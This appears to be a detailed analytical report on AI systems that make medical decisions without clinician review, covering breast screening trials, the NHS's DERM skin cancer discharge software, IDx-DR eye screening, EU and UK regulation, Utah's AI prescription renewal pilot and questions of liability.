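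| | Closed without a reader | Cancers among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mammography | about 10,760 | 2 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Tomosynthesis | about 9,150 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to PRAIM's, where readers in both groups together found one cancer in every 5,800 examinations that a different program had classified as normal. Radiologists may have found more of the software's errors on tomosynthesis only because the slices show cancers that overlapping tissue hides on an ordinary mammogram. The software could have missed just as many cancers on ordinary mammograms without the radiologists noticing, so the difference in rates may not justify delegating ordinary mammograms and keeping tomosynthesis for people.

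In an older simulation, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening, and leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3%. AITIC left 64% unread and missed 11 of the 198 cancers that double reading found, or 5.6%. The programs and patients differed, but a gap this large is a reason to test any such threshold on a new group of women.

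AITIC cannot compare interval cancers between its two strategies because every woman had both, and a cancer found by either one at screening could not become an interval cancer. To make that comparison, a trial of the AI-only pathway would have to leave some women's mammograms unread by radiologists and follow those women for years. Elías-Cabot and colleagues say programmes would first need automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

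### Replacing the second reader in 2026

Programmes are mostly moving from two human readers to one. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables* report that AI is replacing the second reader in Europe, while a radiologist always makes the final interpretation. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial testing this change with 700,000 women at 30 UK sites. MASAI kept two readers for the highest-scoring images, so a programme that drops the second reader for everyone goes further than MASAI did.

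Other approaches add AI without removing any human readers. In the UK study GEMINI, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the mammogram for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it. This resembles the warning in decision referral, except that different people reconsider the images.

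Whichever arrangement a programme chooses, the AI score that determines how many people read a mammogram can mean something different when the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. In a simulation, the software cut reading time by 32% as a second reader and increased cancer detection by 17.7%. When the team ran it on live images at 12 sites, without affecting care, they had to recalibrate the score threshold because the images differed too much from the earlier ones.

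A software update can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, the software used in both MASAI and AITIC, on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers the top score of 10, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. With MASAI's rule unchanged, about 6% of these cancers would therefore have two readers instead of one after the update. About 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with either version.

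### The dispute over Mitchell Katz's proposal

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a Crain's New York Business forum on 25 March 2026, he said the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulations allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he wants AI to read images first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. He expects major savings and better access to breast screening.

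Two other hospital chiefs supported him. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, said the change would be a "game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Radiology Business attributes the claim that AI is better than humans at this work to Lubarsky, but Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes it to Katz.

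Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds because few women screened have cancer. At PRAIM's overall cancer detection rate, a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about 62 times in 10,000. In MASAI, about 18 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer after standard double reading, so Lubarsky's figure probably also covers a much shorter follow-up or leaves out cancers that nobody saw on the images.

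Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Frances Quee, president of the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, wrote in *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz* (2026) that AI should strengthen physicians' judgement and not replace it. Neither of them addressed the trial evidence in these statements. AITIC found more cancers overall even though most images were not read by a person, which is hard to reconcile with Suhail's prediction.

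But AITIC doesn't support Katz's plan as it stands either. The schemes differ in who reads which images.

| | Images the AI considers normal | Images the AI considers suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Usual European practice | Two readers | Two readers |
| PRAIM | Two readers | Two readers, with a warning if one using the AI dismisses the images |
| MASAI | One reader with AI | Two readers with AI |
| AITIC's AI strategy | No reader | Two readers with AI |
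| Katz's proposal | No reader | A radiologist |

US hospitals normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so Katz would remove the only reader, whereas the European schemes save the time of a second one. The risk also depends on the threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, which the reported remarks don't specify. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the software closed 63% of examinations at a cautious threshold and would have missed about 3% of the cancers that double reading found. With a single threshold set to match a radiologist's sensitivity, it cleared 91% of healthy women but missed about 15% of those cancers. Katz's savings would be largest near the second setting, but AITIC tested something closer to the first.

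Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, also disputed the savings. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that radiology staff account for less than 1% of the county system's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would not fix its finances. That figure covers every kind of scan, and mammograms would be only part of it. Brunner also thinks the technology is not ready. Katz's argument about access does not depend on the budget in the same way, because patients may otherwise wait a long time for a human reading where radiologists are scarce.

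## Skin cancer referrals discharged by AI in the NHS

Some NHS hospitals let software discharge patients referred for suspected skin cancer without a dermatologist seeing them. This goes further than the breast screening trials, where radiologists read every woman's mammogram at least once. The London company Skin Analytics makes the software, called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy).

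The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals turn out to be cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that more than 650,000 people joined this urgent pathway in 2023/24, and that 120,000 waited longer than the 28-day target for an answer.

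### From photograph to discharge

After a GP's referral, a healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin. DERM assesses only adults. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) lists further exclusions, including any lesion that is ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, under hair, tattoos or scars, or on the palms, soles or genitals, and any patient with four or more lesions. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible, according to company data that NICE reviewed.

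The software then checks that the picture was taken through a dermoscope and is good enough to use. Of the 1,230 lesions that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, 208 (17%) had unsuitable images, and a dermatologist reviewed those instead.

If the image passes, DERM gives the lesion one of seven labels. Three are the main skin cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma (SCC) and basal cell carcinoma (BCC). The others are intra-epidermal carcinoma (abnormal cells confined to the outer layer of skin), actinic keratosis (sun damage that can turn into cancer), atypical naevus (an unusual mole) and benign. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM labels it as the most dangerous of them.

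If the AI labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to monitor the lesion and seek help if it changes. If the AI labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do. Hospitals can also add a "second read", in which a clinician checks the benign results before discharge.

The scheme resembles the one for COBIx, but it has no equivalent of the rule that a bowel biopsy stays with a pathologist if the endoscopist saw something wrong. A GP has seen something worrying in every skin cancer referral, so each automatic discharge overrides a doctor's suspicion.

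### Results from two hospital sites

HealthDay (2026) reported in October on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites that used AI to discharge people without clinician review. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented the results at a European dermatology meeting in Vienna. HealthDay doesn't name the product but describes it as a class III device, the highest European risk class. Skin Analytics says DERM is the only skin cancer AI with that certification.

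| Share of patients | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI marked for discharge | 37% | 32% |
| AI discharged, after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Dermatologist discharged from the photographs | 24% | 25% |

About one in six of the patients whom the AI marked for discharge at the first site stayed in the pathway, as did about one in five at the second. The exclusions may include people whose skin colour calls for a human review under NICE's rules. Dermatologists working from photographs discharged nearly as many patients as the software did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from using photographs instead of appointments.

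The AI pathway saved an estimated 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, or about 20 minutes per patient, compared with seeing everyone face to face. A hospital that already assesses photographs remotely would save less. HealthDay reports that 12% of patients on the AI pathway needed routine follow-up, compared with 27% under standard remote assessment.

Between 26% and 29% of patients on the AI pathway had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. Some of that gap could come from differences between the two groups of patients. NICE notes that people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer may go straight to a face-to-face appointment, and they would probably need more biopsies whoever assessed them.

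The researchers called false negatives rare and found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". This is weak reassurance, because a discharged patient with a missed cancer may take months to return to a doctor. The results also come from a conference report part-funded by La Roche-Posay, a L'Oréal skincare brand.

### Wrong names, few missed cancers

An independent study by Earnshaw and colleagues covered DERM's first three months at a hospital department in North West England, from November 2024. It compared DERM's labels with laboratory diagnoses. A dermatologist checked the images of everyone DERM would have discharged, so no patient was discharged on the software's decision alone.

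Another 711 cases went straight to an in-person appointment, and 318 of them led to a biopsy. DERM's label matched the precise laboratory diagnosis in 91 of the 318 (28.6%). The dermatologist who saw the patient was right in 61.6% and the referring GP in 22.5%. Yet across all 353 biopsied lesions with a usable label, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists. The comparison is a little unfair to the dermatologists, because the study counted a cancer as missed if the first diagnosis on their form was a harmless condition, even though they had been worried enough to order the biopsy.

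A tool can be good at catching cancer even if it often misnames lesions, because the ordering of its labels favours caution. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being an ordinary mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. If DERM labels 100 such lesions as melanoma, it will be wrong about 95 of them but catch all five cancers. Labelling them all as moles would be right 95 times but miss all five. Only the first policy is useful for deciding who needs to see a dermatologist.

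The choice of lesions also puts DERM at a disadvantage. DERM had sent all 318 to an appointment, where a dermatologist found them suspicious enough to biopsy. This excluded most of the plainly harmless lesions, which DERM is most likely to label correctly, and helps to explain why its specificity in this study was only 21%.

Incorrect diagnosis names from the AI can still do harm on the joint pathway, because the dermatologist sees them. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", which would keep the useful part of the AI's answer and reduce the risk of automation bias.

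The human check is more relevant to automatic discharge. Excluding unsuitable images, dermatologists reviewed 311 cases, apparently those DERM would have discharged. They agreed to discharge 231 and called in the other 80 patients, of whom 35 had a biopsy and four had cancer (three BCCs and one SCC). Four in 311 is 1.3%, but with so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. It could be higher still, because nobody biopsied the 231 discharged cases.

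Earnshaw and colleagues count seven cancers at risk, including three, one of them an invasive melanoma, that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer. Under DERM's usual rule, patients with that label are referred to a dermatologist, so the software wouldn't have discharged these three. They would be in danger at a hospital that put pre-cancers in a slow queue.

### How to read "99.5%"

Skin Analytics (2026) says that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time", citing its own monitoring data. This is a negative predictive value, meaning that about 995 of every 1,000 patients DERM discharges don't have skin cancer. It is different from the share of cancers that DERM finds, which the company puts at about 98%.

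When 6% of referrals are cancers, discharging every patient unseen would be right 94% of the time. The measure's useful range is therefore 94% to 100%, and quite poor software can score well on it. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referrals, 60 of them cancers, and discharges a third.

| Method of choosing the third | Cancers missed | Sensitivity | Discharges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
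| At random | 20 | 67% | 94.0% |
| Weak software | 12 | 80% | 96.4% |
| Better software | 6 | 90% | 98.2% |
| At the company's claimed rate | 1.7 | 97% | 99.5% |

The claimed performance is good because it avoids more than nine in ten of the misses that random discharge would cause. But the software in the second row would discharge one in five people with cancer, and its maker could still advertise that it was right 96% of the time.

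The 6% may be too low for DERM's own patients. NHS England's *Exploring the future* puts urgent skin cancer at around 1 in 10 referrals, and the company's totals of 25,000 cancers in 250,000 patients imply the same rate. With 100 cancers per 1,000 referrals, the 1.7 misses would be 1.7% of all cancers, which fits the company's claim to find about 98%. The rarer cancer is, the easier it is to get a high percentage of all-clears right. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version for ordinary smartphones that people could use in places such as pharmacies. If 1% of users had skin cancer, telling them all they were fine would be right 99% of the time.

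Comparisons between DERM and dermatologists need the same care. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by the consultancy Edge Health. When ruling out melanoma, dermatologists seeing patients face to face were right 98.9% of the time and DERM was right 99.8% of the time. The rate of disease was similar in both cases, so prevalence doesn't explain the difference. But the percentages also depend on how many people each discharges, because a dermatologist or AI system that discharges only patients with the most obviously harmless lesions will make fewer errors per discharge.

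One study in NICE's review shows how large this effect can be. DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 45.0%, while face-to-face dermatologists had 93.8% and 77.4%. For 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, those figures give:

| | Discharged | Cancers missed | Discharges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | 425 | 2.4 | 99.4% |
| Dermatologists | 731 | 3.7 | 99.5% |

The percentages in the last column are almost equal, but the dermatologists missed more cancers and spared about 300 more people further tests. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

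A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Skin Cancer* says that DERM distinguishes benign from cancerous lesions with "nearly 99.7% accuracy", but this figure looks like a rule-out rate mislabelled as accuracy. At the sensitivity and specificity above, DERM would classify about 48% of the 1,000 referrals correctly. A second study in NICE's review found a much higher specificity of 73.3%, which would raise overall accuracy to only about 75%.

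A single detection rate for all skin cancers also doesn't show how well the AI detects the most dangerous ones. In a study led by Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics, a version called DERM+ detected 100% of squamous cell carcinomas, 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas and 93.7% of melanomas, the deadliest of the three, according to Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026). The melanoma rate would matter most in the harm-weighted version of the cost formula.

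### NICE's conditional recommendation

NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM routinely. After a consultation and formal challenges, the final version of 1 May 2025 allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company and the NHS gather evidence. The company must confirm each year that they are doing so, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if they aren't.

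NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. It was less sure that the software would save dermatologists time. A good service in which dermatologists assess photographs may discharge about as many people as DERM does. Some patients DERM removes from the urgent queue will also still need an ordinary appointment for another skin condition.

NHS England supports the recommendation but advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read by a clinician, and to let DERM discharge patients on its own only once staff trust the local set-up. The same lesion could therefore go to a clinician in a hospital's first months of using DERM but lead to an automatic discharge later.

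Patients with black or brown skin get a second read for the whole three years. Most of the criteria for COBIx address a known or suspected weakness, such as a disease the software has not learned, but this one is there because evidence is missing. One of the two main studies that NICE examined included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%. The company's data on darker skin showed no missed cancers, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. Black and Asian patients together account for under 0.5% of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so cases accumulate slowly.

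The extra review is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on the reviewer assessing lesions well. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians assess lesions less accurately in people from these groups, who are therefore more often put on routine waiting lists. If that is right, reviewers could do harm by overturning correct answers. If they could only add referrals and never cancel them, the main downside would be the extra time.

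Hospitals also have to decide which patients the rule covers. Neil Daly, the founder of Skin Analytics, interprets it in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* as covering types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. NICE's 2025 text describes types 1 to 3 as white and types 5 and 6 as brown or black, leaving type 4 unassigned. NICE's clinical experts wanted future studies to measure skin tone with an instrument instead.

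### Should a dermatologist look at everyone?

When NICE published its recommendation, the British Association of Dermatologists said that every patient should have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Earnshaw and colleagues similarly conclude from the four missed cancers in their study that removing human review may be premature.

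Figures in NICE's guidance allow a rough estimate of what such a review would cost. Outside assessors estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means catching three of every five cancers that DERM misses. If one in 200 discharged patients has cancer, as the company's 99.5% figure implies, clinicians would have to review about 333 patients to find one missed cancer. At NICE's price of £8.20 for each review by NHS staff, finding that cancer would cost roughly £2,700.

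The larger drawback of human review is that reviewers send many doubtful cases for further assessment. At two NHS trusts, they overturned 40–50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. At that rate, finding one missed cancer would also mean sending about 130 to 170 people for further assessment, nearly all of them healthy or with something minor. In the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, reviewers called in only 20 people for each cancer found. The evidence so far doesn't show which result is more typical, and this matters a great deal in deciding whether clinicians should review these discharges.

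Dermatologists have other objections that a lower miss rate would not resolve. DERM recognises only a handful of harmless conditions, so a patient can learn that a lesion is benign without learning what it is or how to treat it. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can explain both, and can examine the rest of the skin for lesions that the GP didn't notice. NICE's experts accepted the point about unnoticed lesions but said that full-body checks were not practical with so few staff. The main reply to the objection about diagnosis and treatment is that patients with painful conditions such as psoriasis now wait behind people with harmless moles. Skin Analytics adds that one-third of high-risk skin cancers are wrongly in routine queues, where the wait can be up to 12 months. Freed appointments could help both groups if hospitals gave them to these patients.

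### Consent to an AI-only decision

NHS England recommends that patients receive information and give consent before DERM analyses their images. In the two-site study, 86% of patients agreed to an autonomous decision, and the remaining one in seven or so chose to have a human reviewer. Consent is therefore one of the criteria that determine which cases the AI decides alone.

That 86% is higher than one would expect from research on attitudes. Earnshaw and colleagues cite a study in which the vast majority of patients favoured AI as an aid to clinicians and only a minority accepted it as a standalone tool. Lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment and worried that people discharged by software would not trust the result and go back to their GP. In the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026), more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members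 of the public chose between hypothetical tools for detecting skin cancer. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and people preferred tools used by a clinician to ones they would use alone at home.

The difference may be that patients on the urgent pathway are choosing between the software and a wait, while survey respondents lose nothing by preferring a doctor. Consent rates could also depend on the wording of the patient leaflet. Patients could truthfully be told that an all-clear from DERM is right 99.5% of the time or, using the 6% prevalence figure, that DERM misses about one cancer in 36.

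### Eighteen trusts in South East England

By the spring of 2026, 25 NHS trusts were using DERM, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). In October, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would start using it that autumn, under a three-year rollout. Buckinghamshire, one of those trusts, already had it, so the two numbers can't be added to get a total. Daghni Rajasingam, the region's chief medical officer at NHS England, said the rollout would reassure many people sooner and free thousands of hours of clinical time.

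In its announcement, the company expects that hospitals could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, saving 13,500 consultant hours or 27,000 appointments a year. Elsewhere in the announcement, it puts the share at up to 40%. NHS England estimates around 30%, and the two sites in the October study reached 31% and 25%.

If each saved appointment represents one discharged patient, a 99.5% success rate would mean that about 135 people a year in the region are given the all-clear when they have skin cancer. Dermatologists would have missed some of these cancers too, and many would probably be slow-growing basal cell carcinomas. Still, the number is large enough that the hospitals should be able to count the misses if they check whether discharged patients are later diagnosed with cancer.

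NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028, more than a year before the South East rollout is due to finish. NICE had warned hospitals to allow for a possible change in its guidance when negotiating contract lengths. Stanciuc reports that the value of the South East contract is not public.

Much of the missing evidence should come from a study that NHS England commissioned. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a plan to use the records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, half of them on pathways with DERM. The study will compare DERM discharging patients alone, DERM with remote review by clinicians, remote review without AI, and direct referral to a specialist. University and NHS researchers will analyse the data, and Skin Analytics will have no say in how they interpret the results. The study was still being set up when the South East announcement came out. Because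 it doesn't assign patients at random, differences between the trusts could distort the comparison.

Even a study of that size may not show whether the extra review for darker skin can end. Among 100,000 patients on the DERM pathways, a 6% prevalence would give about 6,000 cancers. If 0.5% of those cancers were in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, there would be 30. If DERM caught all 30, the true miss rate in those groups could still be as high as 10% by the 3/*n* rule.

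## Who permits an AI to decide alone, and who answers for its errors

NICE decided which NHS patients DERM may discharge without a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made a similar decision in 2018 about a test for diabetic eye disease, and the conditions it set serve as criteria for delegating decisions to AI.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Regular eye examinations catch this damage, called retinopathy, early enough for treatment to work well, but fewer than half of patients have them on schedule. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic do the examination without a specialist. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it detects more than mild retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend evaluation for treatment.

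Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, professional photographers took wider images and scans of the retina's thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's result. They were able to grade 852 participants.

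| Software's result | Participants | With more than mild disease | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 238 | 173 | Referral to an eye specialist |
| Not detected | 581 | 25 | Another test at a later date |
| Images not good enough | 33 | 10 | Immediate retest or referral |

Among participants with a result, sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The team had recruited some people with high blood sugar to find more disease, and correcting for this gives 87.2% and 90.7%. Both figures exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the uncertainty range for sensitivity extends below the target, to 81.8%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, but the experts in that test graded the same images as the software, so they could not see disease that the images didn't show.

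One in 23 of the "not detected" results was wrong, which would be a poor rate for a program that closes bowel biopsies. It is easier to accept here because the software caught 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, or 47 of 51 when the retinal scans also counted. Without the software, many of these patients would also have had no examination. A pathologist already reads bowel biopsies, so software that closes those cases removes a check.

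### The FDA's conditions

The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. The trial paper gives the minimum age as 22. If the software cannot produce a result, the clinic must retest the patient immediately or refer them. The trial supports this rule, since 10 of the 33 people without a result had disease that needed a specialist.

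The FDA also warns that patients shouldn't rely on IDx-DR to detect any other disease. Eleven trial participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It isn't meant to detect glaucoma, but a patient who hears "not detected" might assume their eyes are healthy.

The company had to give the FDA a protocol stating how large a software change would require a new submission. This gives clinics some protection against an update that changes the error rate without notice.

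IDx-DR also issues positive results by itself, but an eye specialist then examines the patient. Only a negative result is final until the next test, so the division of work is close to a rule-out.

Regulators had already allowed several devices to work autonomously when Jia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none had been approved for such use. The FDA had authorised IDx-DR, an eye test, almost seven years earlier. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* lists a second autonomous eye test with FDA approval, EyeArt, and Innolitics records a third, from AEYE Health, in 2022. ChestLink also had its European certificate by 2025, and AutoPap had been allowed to file cervical smears since 1998.

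Part of Jia and colleagues' argument still holds after the correction. IDx-DR operates under the same conditions in every clinic, but they want hospitals to help design the criteria and adapt them to local records and equipment. They suggest that the FDA's draft guidance on changes planned in advance might give hospitals that flexibility.

### European device classes

The European Union sorts medical devices into classes by risk, and a higher class brings closer scrutiny. Rule 11 of its medical device regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Under this rule, the class doesn't depend on whether a clinician reviews the output.

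Software that works alone can therefore fall into any of these classes. IDx-DR had a class IIa certificate for autonomous use, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, though it received European certification before Rule 11 applied. ChestLink is in class IIb and DERM in class III.

University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust expects COBIx to be in class IIb, which is hard to reconcile with DERM's class because both programs can miss a cancer. Read literally, Rule 11 seems to put COBIx in class III as well, since a false normal report could delay treatment until a cancer is incurable. The trust's protocol does not explain the choice. Elsewhere it calls COBIx an in-vitro diagnostic device (a test on samples taken from the body), which the EU regulates separately with classes A to D. The manufacturer would need an outside certifying body to accept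 its proposed classification.

### Does the law require a person for every case?

Medical software that needs outside certification also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. When the Act's duties for such devices take effect, Article 14 will require manufacturers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight needed depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The article does not require people to verify each result before anyone acts on it, except for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

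This wording appears to leave room for an AI-only pathway. A laboratory could have pathologists read a sample of closed cases, reopen any case on request, and switch the software off if errors increase. A stricter reading is also possible, because nobody can override a normal report before it goes out if nobody sees it. Under that reading, the manufacturer may have to show that reversing a wrong report afterwards is enough protection.

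European data protection law also restricts important decisions that machines make alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, say that IDx-DR complies but don't explain how. They add that the company trains the staff who operate the software and the physicians who order the test to discuss its use with patients.

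In Britain, whether an AI may decide alone depends on how the image was made. Nash and colleagues point out that radiation rules still require a person to sign a chest X-ray report. Those rules exist because X-rays expose patients to radiation, so they don't cover photographs of skin or slides of tissue. An NHS hospital can therefore let DERM discharge someone referred with suspected cancer, but can't let ChestLink report a routine chest X-ray as normal on its own.

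### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

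The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The software may not start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled drug, and the company also excluded injections and drugs for attention deficit disorder. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the software checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

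Unlike a closed biopsy, a prescription renewal still passes through a person's hands. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from the AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Deferring to a doctor is also less clearly the safe choice for renewals, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting may come to harm.

Doctronic gains autonomy in stages. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal. In the second, physicians check 10% of cases, and in the third they check cases at random. Accounts differ on when the first stage ends. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review say that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a review of the first 250 patients in total, followed by a retrospective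 check of the next 1,000.

If 250 patients with one renewal each were spread over 191 drugs, they would provide an average of little more than one test per drug. Even 250 error-free renewals in a single class would be compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. A second physician reviewed those and approved most of them, so at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the software's referrals overly cautious.

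For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply about 720 recommended renewals, of which about 22 satisfied neither physician. Without review, the software would have sent all 22 to a pharmacy, though some may well have been harmless. The 97% figure is also generous because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could improve the software's record but never worsen it. CAIMAN's error review for bowel biopsies had the same weakness.

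A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might have had no reason to suspect it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The company's other headline figure, a 99.2% match rate with clinicians, comes from 500 urgent care cases, not renewals, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

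In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot, which the board had learned about only after launch. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the board's argument that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The two sides have since formed a working group.

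That reply addresses the concern about immediate danger but not the objection to the later stages. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, so it had tested the joint pathway but not yet the AI-only one. The company says it can adjust the software to approve more renewals now that reviewers have found it too cautious. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry for that change, and an adjusted version would arguably need its own set of reviewed cases.

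### Clinicians as liability sinks

A clinician who reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision is usually responsible for that decision. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts take this view and treat the AI as a tool like any other diagnostic test.

Jia and colleagues object that a clinician can become a "liability sink", a person who takes all the blame for harm that an AI largely caused. The term comes from a 2024 article led by Tom Lawton, one of their co-authors. They accept that clinicians should be liable for their own decisions, but argue that clinicians often don't understand how the software reached its answer well enough to judge it. The lung pathology trial gives this some support, because pathologists failed to correct most of the AI's errors. Holding them responsible for those errors assumes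 that they could reasonably have caught them.

The law may also encourage clinicians to agree with the software. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, describe an analysis of eight situations in which a doctor uses an autonomous AI and a patient might sue. The doctor risks liability in two of them, either by rejecting correct advice that matches standard care or by following wrong advice that departs from it. Mock jurors often excused doctors who had followed the wrong advice. Saenz and colleagues conclude that trusting a rigorously validated system should reduce a doctor's legal risk. This incentive is awkward on the joint pathway, where the clinician is there to disagree when the software is wrong.

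### Where the blame goes when no clinician looks

When an AI decides alone, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. The American Medical Association recommends that developers of autonomous systems accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava say that Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, accepts liability for the AI's performance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional.

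Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, co-wrote the paper by Saenz and colleagues. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, also cites him for the view that developers should answer for autonomous products that clinics use properly, and clinicians for assistive ones. So the principle comes partly from a company that sells an autonomous product, though it could cost the company money.

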